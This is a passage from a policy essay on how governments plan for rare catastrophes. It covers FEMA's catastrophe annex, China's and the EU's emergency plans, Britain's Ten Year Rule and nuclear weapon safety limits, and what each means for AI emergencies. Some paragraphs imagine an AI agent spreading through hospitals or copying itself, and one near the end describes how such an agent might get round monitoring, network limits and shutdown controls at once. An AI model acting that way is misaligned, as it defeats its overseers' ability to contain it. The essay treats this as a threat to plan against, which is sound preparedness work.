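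However, this proves less than the table implies. The storyline about discount offers is uncertain at the beginning, because attackers might not try the scheme and it might not fool the system. It ends in a power cut, which emergency planners understand well. They know, for example, how long a hospital's generator runs on one tank of fuel. Response planning starts at the end of the chain, where AI failures look most like other disasters. The end is as uncertain as the beginning only for the most severe outcomes, such as a permanent loss of control, and for those "not applicable" may be right.

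Other parts of the assessment also suggest that the row should not be left empty. In its final chapter, the assessment says that civil defence, government capacity and a more resilient society would help with many, and possibly all, of the six risks. It also recommends that planners deal with uncertainty that research cannot remove by testing strategies against a wide range of scenarios and running games and exercises, and it lists AI as one of the risks suited to this approach.

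But it also advises governments to develop plans where "adequate evidence" supports the risk assessment, as it does for small asteroids and stronger hurricanes. An agency short of staff could easily follow this advice and ignore the rest. It would then require a minimum standard of evidence instead of a minimum likelihood. It would plan for small asteroids because scientists understand them, but not for AI, however likely or harmful an AI failure might be.

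### Planning without knowing the cause

Congress had already written most of the answer into the Act. It tells Homeland Security to add an annex to each of the plans that coordinate federal agencies in a disaster. The annex must contain a strategy for meeting the basic needs of civilians after a catastrophe, and the U.S. Code lists what its authors have to assume:

- Several levels of critical infrastructure are destroyed or offline, possibly including transport, communications, energy, healthcare and water.
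- State and local governments are equally affected or can barely function.
- The emergency is more than they can handle under existing disaster laws.
- The armed forces are busy with an armed or cyber conflict, or for some other reason can't help much.

None of these assumptions depends on the cause of the disaster, so a strategy that met them would be useful after a nuclear attack, a solar storm or an AI failure that took down the grid.

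Shared plans also avoid much of the argument about how likely each threat is. Suppose stores of fuel, food and spare transformers cost $200 million a year and would prevent $100 billion of damage in a month-long national blackout. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of such a blackout is above 1 in 500. If officials put the chance from war, solar storms and ordinary cyberattacks at 1 in 200, they can justify the stores without estimating the chance from AI.

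Willis and colleagues looked for measures that people could support even if they disagreed about how much weight catastrophes deserve. They review the objection that concern for the far future neglects people who are suffering now, which the political scientist Joseph Nye described as a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Spare generators, for example, would help a town in next year's hurricane as well as in a catastrophe.

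The Act's assumptions cover infrastructure that is already down, but not an AI agent that is still active during repairs. Britain's plans for common consequences have the same gap. The extra preparations, such as a list of contacts at AI developers and a clear power to order a shutdown, would be cheap. If they cost $2 million a year and would prevent $10 billion of damage in an AI emergency, they would be worth having as long as the yearly chance of such an emergency was above 1 in 5,000. The annex would be a natural place for them, since it must describe the legal authorities the government would use.

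### FEMA since the assessment

It is unclear whether Homeland Security has written the annex, and the Act sets no deadline for it. FEMA must lead a national exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex, and Homeland Security must report to Congress within a year of the exercise. Neither is due until the annex exists. The Act gives Homeland Security no new powers beyond coordinating the assessments and reports.

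*Senate Report 117-254* describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a committee to report on whether the government's plans for keeping itself running were adequate for each risk it identified. The final Act has no such check. With one, officials would have had to assess whether those plans were adequate for an AI catastrophe, a question they have left open.

FEMA's 2010 statement of doctrine, *The Federal Emergency Management Agency Publication 1* (2010), described a mission to prepare for, respond to and recover from "all hazards". In May 2025 Cameron Hamilton, then the agency's acting head, told Congress that it had become an overextended bureaucracy "attempting to manage every type of emergency". He wanted it to support states only when a disaster truly exceeded their capacity (Hamilton, 2025). The administration fired him that month but later brought him back, and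 in August 2026 he became FEMA's first permanent administrator of President Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*).

In September 2026 Hamilton issued a memorandum that redefined emergency management as the "strategic coordination of emergency services" to keep people and property safe and essential operations running. Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that the new definition took effect immediately. It doesn't mention causes, so it covers AI emergencies like any others. But it also omits preparation, which is the purpose of the Act's annex and exercise.

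On 20 October Hamilton told states to get ready to handle disasters on their own, according to *'Batshit Insane'* (2026), a report from the left-wing news site Common Dreams. Richardson, a former acting head of FEMA, describes in *Last Chance* a leaked agency plan to wind down routine disaster aid within six months. He supports the idea but doubts that it will happen. Brown (2026) found in September that states don't know how much federal help to expect (*FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*).

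A smaller FEMA could be better prepared for catastrophes if states dealt with ordinary floods, because federal staff would have more time for events that overwhelm states, which are the events the Act covers. But people learn to run disaster responses by running them, and an agency that rarely sends out supplies may do it badly when several regions need them at once. Stronger state agencies would help with a contained AI failure, such as an attack on one state's hospitals, but would help less in the situation Congress told planners to assume, in which state governments can barely function.

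FEMA's legal role in an AI emergency is also uncertain. The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, defines "emergency" and "major disaster", but FEMA has helped in incidents that met neither definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*. An AI agent that disabled computers across the country without damaging any buildings might also fall outside both definitions, and officials could lose time deciding who was in charge.

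Some of the preventive measures that Willis and colleagues counted on are also gone. They cited President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required AI developers to share safety test results with the government and agencies to assess the dangers of AI to critical infrastructure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Any federal plan written since then for responding to loss of control has attracted little public notice.

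## AI in the emergency plans of China, the European Union and other states

China's national emergency plan calls for officials to watch for problems with AI, but doesn't list AI failure among the emergencies they must respond to. The European Union has written ten disaster scenarios, none of them about AI, although its researchers have named AI as a new threat. In Canada, a government foresight office has ranked AI among the most serious disruptions the country might face, but that office doesn't write emergency plans.

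### China's 2025 plan

The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the plan on 25 February 2025, and Zhengzhou Daily (2025) printed its text. The previous version was nearly 20 years old, according to *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025), a newsletter from 北京大学城市治理研究院, a Peking University institute that wants AI to help run emergency management.

The plan covers events that happen suddenly, cause or could cause serious harm to society, and call for an emergency response. It sorts them into natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to public order, such as terrorism and financial crises. It has no planning horizon or minimum likelihood, so officials don't have to estimate an event's odds before the plan applies.

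AI appears once, in a long list of things that local governments and departments must monitor. The list also includes the weather, earthquakes, objects in space, infectious diseases, unusual movements in financial markets and data security. Officials must look for early signs of an emergency, share what they find, and recommend warnings and countermeasures. The Chinese term used in the list, *rengong zhineng anquan*, can mean either AI safety or AI security, so it could cover a model that escapes human control, hackers who attack a model, or both.

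The plan doesn't specify what officials should measure to monitor AI, or which companies should give them information before anything goes wrong. A flood agency, by comparison, can monitor a river because it has gauges and knows which water level is dangerous.

AI failures are also missing from the plan's list of accidents, but it includes cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents, alongside fires and nuclear accidents. The Cyberspace Administration of China coordinates the response to the three kinds of security incident. If an AI agent broke into hospital computers, the break-in would probably count as a cybersecurity incident, so a national agency would be responsible for it from the start. The plan doesn't explain why it mentions AI only under monitoring. One possible reason is that AI failures were expected to take the form of incidents already on the list.

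Suppose such an agent spread from a cloud company to hospitals in two provinces. The plan would require the following steps:

1. The company acts at once to contain the agent and reports truthfully to the local government.
2. Local officials report to their superiors. If the incident could grow into a major one, they must do so immediately, whatever its current grade.
3. The two provinces respond together, or the central government takes charge.
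4. If the event is improbable, dangerous and outside normal experience, officials promptly raise the level of the response.

The last step is unusual because it gives rare events more attention than common ones, whereas a likelihood floor gives them less. But it applies only after an event has begun and doesn't oblige anyone to prepare, so officials could raise the response to the highest level and still not know whom to call at the company that made the model.

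The plan allows governments to suspend business, production and transport after issuing a warning. They might be able to use this power to shut down a data centre, although the drafters seem to have had storms and epidemics in mind.

### Chinese rules for AI companies

A guide for companies that provide generative AI contains some of the missing detail. TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards, adopted it on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025). The guide explains how to classify and grade incidents, and what to do at each stage of the response.

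MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) lists ten categories of incident, including data leaks and cyberattacks. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes three main types (content, data and network attacks) and four levels of severity. The national plan also has four grades for accidents, which should help companies and local governments agree on how serious an incident is.

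According to MLex, severity depends partly on how important the AI service and its data are, and on how much the business loses. These criteria work well for a chatbot that leaks customers' records, but less well for an AI agent that has started copying itself to other computers. In the first hour, the agent might have cost its owner only a few dollars of computing time, so a grade based on losses would be low just when the agent was easiest to stop. The national plan's rule about reporting incidents that could grow would help here if the company recognised the danger.

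China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on the same day as the guide. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) describes a change from a fixed list of risks to a method for managing AI over its whole life cycle. One of the framework's principles is to prevent loss of control. China's policy for AI developers therefore addresses loss of control, but its emergency plan does not name it. Similarly, the British technology department kept such scenarios in its own risk register.

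Later measures have followed the same division. Lawmakers revised the Cybersecurity Law partly because of AI, and the amendments took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IP Helpdesk's *Regulating AI and Strengthening Legal Liability* (2025). TC260 and other Chinese standards bodies are also drafting safety standards for AI. These standards can make a failure less likely, but the emergency plan matters most after one has happened.

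The State Council also has a plan to modernise the emergency response system between 2026 and 2030. Its tasks concern workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief, according to Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026). The five years are a timetable for improving the system, so they don't set how far ahead officials should look for new dangers.

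### The EU's promised assessment

The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) commits the EU to managing threats and hazards "independently of their nature or origin", which is broad enough to include AI failure. Its opening account of the dangers facing Europe covers war, sabotage, cyberattacks, disinformation, pandemics and climate change, but doesn't mention AI.

The European Commission's *Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) criticises the EU for reacting to crises instead of anticipating them, partly because nobody has assessed all the risks together, including how one can set off another. Its first action is to produce such an assessment, for which the attached action plan gives an indicative date of 2026. The Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief will draw on scientific research, satellite data, national assessments and member states' intelligence.

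The strategy doesn't set a planning horizon, a likelihood scale or a harm threshold for the assessment. The horizon will matter especially for AI, because a two-year horizon mostly covers systems already in use, while a ten-year horizon also covers systems that nobody has designed yet. The assessors could give AI a range of estimates for several periods, but would then have trouble placing it on a single chart with steadier hazards such as volcanoes.

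The strategy promises to present the assessment to the European Parliament and the Council "when relevant". It doesn't promise to publish it.

### Ten European disaster scenarios

The Commission already has a narrower set of scenarios, which it uses to plan help for countries hit by disasters. It began work on them in 2023 with national experts and researchers. Each is a plausible worst case with effects across borders and sectors, according to the European Commission's *Advancing risk management and resilience-building in Europe* (2025). The subjects are:

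- a severe nuclear accident
- extreme winter weather with a cyber component
- an extreme heatwave
- an energy crisis
- a severe pandemic
- armed conflict
- a terrorist attack
- a tsunami caused by an earthquake
- pollution of inland waters and coasts
- a volcanic eruption

The details are secret. An attacker in one of the scenarios may use AI, but none of the ten is about AI failure itself.

The Commission selected the hazards to reflect the breadth of the risks facing the EU, and gives no reason for leaving AI out. The results of the exercise help it set targets for the equipment that the EU can send to a disaster, such as firefighting planes, field hospitals and emergency supplies. The most likely explanation, though it is only an inference, is that an AI failure might not call for any equipment that a cyberattack or an energy crisis doesn't already require. The timing may also have mattered,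 since AI agents could do much less in 2023.

The first explanation is a fair reason not to buy equipment specifically for AI failures, but the Commission also learned from the scenarios that the EU needs better coordination between sectors and with organisations outside civil protection. Coordination would probably be the hardest part of an AI emergency in Europe. The affected hospitals might be in Belgium, the data centres in Ireland and the model's developer in California. Officials working through an AI scenario would have to find out who could contact whom and which government could order a shutdown.

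The Commission plans to set up a crisis coordination hub, which could bring these parties together. But the hub will support the services in charge of each sector without taking over their responsibilities, so it probably couldn't order a shutdown. The strategy also calls for regular exercises across the EU, with private companies where relevant. An AI developer could take part even before the Commission writes an AI scenario. The Commission says it may add scenarios as risks change.

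Some of the strategy's other measures would help whatever the cause of the emergency. For example, the Commission wants households to be able to manage on their own for at least 72 hours. Seventy-two hours would not cover a week-long power cut, but it would give the authorities time to organise help. For the specific danger of losing control of a model, the EU relies mainly on duties for developers, including those in the AI Act's code of practice.

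### A different threat assessment

On 9 July 2026 the EU released the Council of the European Union's *Common Understanding* (2026), a separate document that is easy to confuse with the promised assessment. It covers the EU's strategic environment and grew out of the Strategic Compass, a 2022 security and defence plan. Fiott (2026), a defence researcher, describes its main concerns as Russia, China, and Europe's dependence on others for raw materials, technology and finance.

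Fiott points out that the 20-page document doesn't mention Greenland, despite American interest in annexing it, and suggests that the EU may have had political reasons for the omission. Officials can leave a known danger out of a public document, so the lack of an AI scenario in the EU's public list is weak evidence of what they privately believe. It is better evidence of what they have prepared for, because emergency services in 27 countries can't rehearse a scenario they haven't been given.

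Recognising a threat doesn't guarantee action either. Fiott recalls American studies that correctly predicted much of how a war with Iran would go but didn't change American policy.

### What the Commission's researchers found

AI features more in the work of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, than in the scenarios. A JRC brief proposed updating the EU's overview of risks with new threats "like AI", cyber threats, pollution and climate tipping points. In July 2025 the centre published an analysis of 47 natural and human-made risks, according to the European Commission's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing* (2025). The analysis also considers unlikely but very damaging events and is meant to support the preparedness strategy, according to PreventionWeb's *Analysis of risks Europe is facing*.

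A separate foresight study for the European Commission identified 40 risks and used a Delphi survey, which usually questions experts over several rounds, to judge how severe each could be. It rated three as potentially existential for humanity: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". The third is broader than loss of control of an AI system. It is also too general for an emergency planner, who would need a particular event with a beginning, a duration and a number of people affected.

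In September 2026 the centre published a study of how Europe could cope with disasters up to 2040. The study lists AI-enabled autonomous tools among 12 emerging technologies that could make Europe more resilient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warned on disaster resilience gaps as 2040 risks could overwhelm systems* (2026). AI systems could become much more capable over those 14 years, but the researchers were looking for technologies that would help in a disaster.

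The two roles can conflict. If a flood warning service and a hospital's booking system both depend on the same AI model, one fault could disable both. This would be a common-cause failure, as when a flood disables two emergency generators in the same basement. An agency that adopts AI to respond to disasters needs to know whether it could still respond without the AI.

### Smaller states and Canada

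European countries report their main risks to the Commission. The 2025 report on risk management lists floods, extreme weather, nuclear accidents, drought and disease as the most frequently reported, and notes growing attention to industrial accidents and cyberattacks. It doesn't name AI as a risk.

Most countries still assess one risk at a time, but more than a third now use some form of foresight. Belgium, Ireland and the Netherlands have added horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of important developments, to their risk assessments. With horizon scanning, countries can include AI in these assessments before it has caused a disaster.

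Countries differ in what they do after analysts notice a warning sign. The Netherlands scores scenarios, so its analysts would have to turn a general worry about AI into a specific event and judge how likely and how harmful it is. Ireland publishes a list of strategic risks, which can include AI without a scenario or a score. The Irish method is quicker and avoids a dispute over the odds, but the Dutch method is more useful to a hospital manager who needs to know how long the computers might be down.

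In 2024 the Canadian government's foresight office, Policy Horizons Canada, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a study of 35 possible disruptions. "Artificial intelligence runs wild" was among the ten that scored highest for likelihood and impact combined. The study estimated how soon each disruption could happen, but didn't use a fixed time period to decide which ones to include. The office presents the disruptions as plausible, not as predictions, which is a lower standard of evidence than an emergency planner would normally want.

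Ministers can use a ranking of this kind to decide what deserves more study, but they can't convert it into a return period, because a disruption that people rate 4 out of 5 for likelihood isn't necessarily twice as likely as one they rate 2. Canada's emergency services would still need a scenario to work out what to prepare.

| Document | Planning horizon | Likelihood floor | Place of AI | Reason for that place |
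|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's emergency plan, 2025 | None | None | Something to monitor, not a named type of emergency | None given; drafters may expect AI failures to fit existing types |
| EU disaster scenarios | Not public | No public figure; scenarios must be "plausible" | No AI failure scenario | None given; probably the focus on equipment for disasters |
| EU risk and threat assessment, planned for 2026 | Not set in the strategy | Not set in the strategy | Not settled in the strategy | None given |
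| Canada's foresight study, 2024 | Estimated for each disruption | No figure; disruptions must be plausible | Ranked disruption | Given: scores for likelihood and impact |

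## Military planning assumptions and weapon safety limits

Armed forces prepare for dangers that depend on other people's decisions, so they have no equivalent of a flood record to plan from. Between the world wars, the British government told its services to assume there would be no great war for ten years. The United States sizes its forces to fight a chosen number of wars at once. American officials set a maximum probability for the accidental explosion of a nuclear weapon, but nobody can test directly whether a weapon meets it.

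### Britain's Ten Year Rule

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to budget on the assumption that the empire would not fight a great war in the next ten years. The Cabinet wanted to help the chancellor cut spending.

At first the ten-year period of assumed peace had a fixed end. In March 1923 an MP asked whether the services still had to assume ten years of peace "from 1919", and the prime minister said they did, according to Hansard (1923). About six years of the period then remained. In 1928, when one year remained, the chancellor, Winston Churchill, asked for new assumptions. The Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet, proposed "that at any given date there will be no major war for ten years".

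Under this wording, the end of the period moved forward by a day every day. In July 1928 the services were planning for peace until July 1938, and by March 1932 they were planning for peace until March 1942. According to the British Cabinet's *The Basis of Service Estimates*, the committee included safeguards. It would review the assumption every year before the services drew up their budgets, and any department that thought circumstances had changed had to ask for an earlier review.

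The change to a rolling period reversed the burden of proof. Under a fixed period, ministers would have had to decide in 1929 whether to assume more years of peace, but under a rolling one the assumption stayed in force until somebody persuaded them to drop it. Prime Minister Ramsay MacDonald wanted to drop it in 1931, but the foreign secretary objected. The Cabinet abandoned the assumption in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

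Britain went to war in September 1939, so the rolling assumption was correct for its first 14 months and wrong for its last two and a half years. Nobody could have known this at the time, so a better criticism is that the rule ignored how long rearmament would take. An assumption of peace does little harm if a country can rearm faster than a threat can develop. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, warned the committee that Britain could be nine and a half years from being prepared. Modernising the navy would have taken even longer, about 15 years at the replacement rate Britain accepted in a 1930 treaty, according to *Introductory*, the opening chapter of M. M. Postan's official history of British war production.

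### What the rule did to the armed forces

Britain's total defence spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £102 million in 1932. Most of that drop came in the first two years, as Britain dismantled its wartime forces. Postan's figures for weapons and military stores are a better guide to the later years.

| Year ending March | Navy | Air force | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1924 | £11.8 million | £4.9 million | £2.6 million |
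| 1928 | £16.3 million | £7.6 million | £1.8 million |
| 1931 | £10.7 million | £8.9 million | £1.5 million |
| 1933 | £10.7 million | £7.8 million | £1.6 million |

The navy's spending rose by more than a third between 1924 and 1928, while the original rule was in force, then fell by a third over the next five years, which included the start of the Great Depression. The army did worst. Of its 375 tanks in 1936, 304 were officially obsolete, and in 1937 it was still using wooden dummies in place of heavier tanks on manoeuvres.

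Britain's arms industry also shrank, from at least four major armament firms in 1913 to only one by 1934. Westland, an aircraft company, tried to stay in business by making steel beer barrels. Replacing lost factories and skilled workers takes longer than reversing a one-year budget cut.

Historians used to blame Churchill for the Ten Year Rule, which they held responsible for much of Britain's weakness in the 1930s. In the 1980s the historian John Ferris showed that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924 and became a strong tool of Treasury control only in the mid-1920s. Churchill also cut the services' budgets less than the chancellors before and after him. But he badly misjudged the threat, saying as chancellor that there was not the "slightest chance" of war with Japan in his lifetime (quoted by Robert Gates, a former US defense secretary, in a 2012 article from the International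 Churchill Society).

Other historians dispute how weak Britain was, or why. Maiolo (2014), in *Did the Royal Navy Decline between the Two World Wars?*, calls the navy's decline a myth. A London School of Economics thesis, *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, finds that officials neglected specialist arms makers mainly because ordinary firms had produced so many weapons in the First World War. Officials expected these firms to do so again, and so thought rearmament would take less time.

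Delays after 1932 also limit how much the rule can be blamed for Britain's lack of preparation. When the Cabinet dropped the rule, ministers said this did not justify higher spending during an economic crisis. The first air programme designed to fight a war rather than to impress Germany came in February 1936. Until 1938 the government would not let rearmament interfere with normal trade, according to *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, Postan's next chapter. Some of the delay was useful because the Air Staff did not want to fill its squadrons with aircraft that the Spitfire would soon make obsolete. The rule helps to explain why Britain had so little military capacity in 1932, particularly in its army and factories, but later governments had seven years to correct this and were slow to start.

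### How many wars at once

American military planners plan for a number of wars rather than a number of years. They choose a few hypothetical conflicts, work out what forces each would need, and decide how many the military should be able to handle at once. The table is based mainly on *The Next National Defense Strategy* (Hoffman 2025), by a former Pentagon official.

| Document | What the forces must be able to do |
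|---|---|
| 1993 review | Defeat two regional opponents at nearly the same time |
| 2001 review | Defeat two opponents swiftly and overthrow one of them |
| 2010 review | Win two large land campaigns, or one air and naval campaign plus a second conflict |
| 2014 review | Defeat one regional opponent, and deny a second its aims or make it pay heavily |
| 2018 strategy | Win one war against a great power and deter an attack elsewhere |
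| 2022 strategy | Much the same, with China as the main threat |
| 2026 strategy | Win one major war, while allies take the lead in a second |

Planners have good reasons to avoid probabilities here. Wars between great powers are too rare and too different from one another to provide a useful frequency. The size of the force also affects the odds, since a stronger army may deter an attack, whereas a higher dike does not make a storm less likely. A planner would therefore need to know the size of the force before estimating the chance of a second war, but the estimate was supposed to determine that size.

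Planners who use scenarios still need to think about likelihood. RAND's *The U.S. Department of Defense's Planning Process Components and Challenges* (2019) found that officials rarely examine seriously how likely several wars are to happen together, and concluded that choosing a combination to prepare for involves "guesswork rather than meaningful strategic judgment".

The missing figure matters. Suppose two regions each have a 4% yearly chance of a war that would involve the United States. If the wars are independent, both will start in the same year about once in 625 years. But if a war in either region has a 25% chance of tempting an aggressor to start one in the other, two wars would overlap about once in 50 years, and relying on a force built for one war would look much riskier.

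Hoffman thinks the fear of opportunistic attacks is exaggerated. The Soviet Union did not take advantage in Europe when American forces were busy in Korea and Vietnam, and he says that Russia and China made no sudden moves during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq until Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But four wars are a small sample. If each had a 25% chance of prompting an opportunistic attack, there would be a 32% chance that none did.

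Hoffman also defends the one-war standard as a deliberate choice by defence leaders in 2018 to accept a greater risk of being unprepared for a second war over the next few years so that they could spend more on modern weapons for later. That was more careful than the Ten Year Rule, because they named the risk and the years it covered. But the Biden administration adopted the same reasoning in 2022, so the period of accepted risk still shifted to later years, and Hoffman concedes that the modern weapons have arrived more slowly than planned.

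In 1997 a commission created by Congress worried that the two-war standard had become "a means of justifying the current force structure". Large organisations can choose scenarios that require what they already have. RAND found that narrowing many possible wars to a handful could be subjective and arbitrary.

Under the current strategy, which dates from January 2026, European members of NATO are expected to handle any Russian attack if the United States is fighting China, according to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*. The public version does not discuss how large the forces should be. Later in 2026, Montgomery wrote in *Simultaneity* that the United States already faced three problems at once: combat against Iran, Russia's war in Europe and growing Chinese pressure on Taiwan. American forces were fighting only Iran, so this is not yet the failure that critics of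 the one-war standard predict, but ships and missiles sent to fight Iran cannot also deter China.

In *Scenario Planning And Strategy In The Pentagon*, Michael Fitzsimmons argues that scenarios have been most useful for developing particular weapons and abilities, and less useful for setting strategy or the size of the force. A scenario about Taiwan can show that the navy would run out of missiles in a week, but not whether those missiles are worth more than another army division.

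### One in a million per accident

The first American atomic bombs were fairly safe to transport because crews kept the nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the nuclear material inside the weapon. From then on, only switches and similar devices prevented an accident from causing a nuclear explosion.

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reports that the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and that a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. Investigators later found that short circuits and human error had set the same kind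 of switch to the armed position on other flights.

Officials had already tried to decide what chance of an accidental explosion was acceptable. One 1950s study assumed that the public would tolerate about as many deaths a year from nuclear accidents as from natural disasters such as hurricanes. Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* does not endorse this assumption. Under that assumption, if natural disasters killed 500 people a year and an explosion would kill 50,000, the limit would be one explosion per century. The study recommended a limit of 1 in 125 a year for atomic bombs, which is an 8% chance of at least one explosion in a decade. It recommended 1 in 100,000 a year for the more powerful hydrogen bombs.

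By the 1960s, agencies were using several figures and did not agree on what they meant. Some gave the chance of an explosion once an accident had happened, while others included the chance of the accident. A figure might apply to one weapon or all of them, and to one year or a weapon's whole life. The United States had about 30,000 nuclear weapons, so a 1 in a million chance per weapon per year would mean a 3% yearly chance of an explosion somewhere and a 45% chance over 20 years.

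In March 1968 Carl Walske, the defense secretary's assistant for atomic energy, settled the definitions. His limits apply before a weapon receives the signal that prepares it for use:

- In normal storage and handling, the chance of a nuclear explosion must not exceed 1 in a billion over the lifetime of a weapon.
- In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, it must not exceed 1 in a million per weapon for each accident.
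- If the conventional explosive inside goes off from a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below 1 in a million.

With 30,000 weapons, the first limit allows a chance of about 1 in 33,000 that any of them will ever explode in normal conditions. Weaver says the limits are essentially still in force. Engineers have to prove that the likelihood of a danger is below these limits, whereas the UK register's planners use a likelihood floor to decide which dangers they can ignore.

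### Arguing for a number nobody can test

Engineers would need about 3 million accidents without a nuclear explosion to be 95% confident that the chance of one is below 1 in a million per accident. Thirty such accidents would only show, with the same confidence, that the chance is below about 10%. Sandia could not run millions of crash tests either. Its new safety department decided that the record of past accidents was too short, and the range of possible accidents too wide, for a useful calculation.

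Weapon safety engineers burned and crushed circuit boards to study how components fail, and found that many assumptions about them were wrong. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch, and melted boards could create new electrical paths. The engineers displayed the remains in a "burned board room" for managers and visiting officials.

They then worked out a design that should be safe in an accident even if nobody had foreseen its details:

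1. A metal barrier keeps stray electricity away from the parts that set off the explosion.
2. A switch called a strong link lets power through only after it receives a complex signal that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A wrong signal locks it.
3. A part called a weak link is essential to the explosion and fails early. In a fire, it melts well before the barrier or the strong link gives way, and the weapon becomes harmless.

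Engineers can support a claim that a device fails no more than 1 time in 1,000, but they cannot show that any single device fails as rarely as 1 time in a million. If two separate sets of safeguards each fail 1 time in 1,000, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. With three sets, the chance that all fail is 1 in a billion.

As with the reactor fault tree, the multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that 1% of the failures in one set come from a cause that also defeats the others, such as an unusually hot fire. The chance that they all fail is then at least 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. That is ten times the limit for accidents, and a third set with the same weakness would not lower that minimum.

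Goldsboro shows how misleading it can be to assume that safety mechanisms fail independently. Suppose an engineer in 1960 had thought each of the four mechanisms would fail in 1 accident out of 30. If the failures were independent, all four would fail in about 1 accident out of 810,000, close to Walske's later limit, and exactly three would fail in about 1 out of 7,000. Three failed at Goldsboro, when the United States had recorded only a few dozen accidents and incidents. The failures more likely had a common cause, because a bomb falling from a disintegrating plane goes through much of what it would go through in a deliberate attack.

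Weaver is confident that the newer design meets Walske's limits in any accident. The argument for this is much better than the earlier one because it relies on physical facts such as melting points. But his confidence still depends on the engineers having thought of every shared weakness, and Weaver points out that designers in the 1950s also believed their weapons were safe.

The safer design also took decades to reach the weapons. Military officers worried that each added safety device could stop a bomb from working in a war. Only half of the stockpile had the new features by 1990, more than 20 years after Walske's memo. *Nuclear weapon safety*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reported that there was too little data on some weapons for a credible safety analysis.

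Walske's limits also leave out some of the harm that accidents have done. When a B-52 crashed near Palomares, Spain, in 1966, the conventional explosives in two of its bombs exploded and scattered radioactive material. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. In 1968, a fire destroyed four bombs at Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the ice. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, so both would count as successes under the limits. The US military ended its round-the-clock bomber flights the day after the Thule accident, which reduced the number of accidents more directly than safety switches could.

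### Failure limits for autonomous weapons

One aim of the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons is to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended attacks, but the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human input, and it requires developers to test hardware and software in realistic conditions. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off the attack or ask for instructions. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use.

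Breaking off an attack resembles a weak link in a nuclear bomb, because it makes the weapon harmless in conditions it wasn't built for. But a goal of minimising failures doesn't set a failure rate at which a weapon passes testing. A numerical limit would be easier to justify for autonomous drones than for nuclear bombs, since testers can run a drone through thousands of simulated attacks. About 3,000 without a failure would support, with 95% confidence, a claim that the drone fails in no more than 1 in 1,000 attacks, at least in the simulated conditions. Whether that is good enough depends on how many drones the military uses. If it sends out 1,000 with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one attacks the wrong target, but if they share a software flaw, they could all do so on the same day.

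Sandia's method would be much harder to apply to loss of control. A developer might have one system to monitor an AI agent, another to restrict its internet access and a third to shut it down, and might estimate that each fails 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these would give 1 in a billion, but only if the failures were independent. A capable agent trying to finish a task could look for a way around all three safeguards, which a fire cannot do, and one stolen administrator's password might defeat them together. Engineers also know the temperature at which a weak link melts, but nobody has a comparable figure for when an AI system would stop working before its safeguards failed.

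### What Congress asked the Pentagon to plan for

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to look further ahead. It created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, chaired by the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. The committee of senior defence officials must forecast how AI will develop, assess what rival countries are doing, analyse threats and write policies to reduce risks, according to Lawfare. Its remit includes artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. The committee must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

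The Ten Year Rule suggests that the committee should avoid renewing the same assumption at every meeting. If its members kept assuming that general AI was at least ten years away, the Pentagon could still be ten years from being ready when the systems arrived. Quarterly meetings give them more chances to change their minds than British officials had. The members would also need to estimate how long the preparations would take and agree in advance which developments would end the assumption.

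Another part of the act covers AI that the Pentagon already uses. It requires a team to write standards for the performance, testing and security of AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The team has until 2028 to assess the department's major systems. If AI keeps improving at its recent pace, many of the models in use today will be obsolete by then, so the standards may matter more than the first assessments.

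### Human control of nuclear weapons

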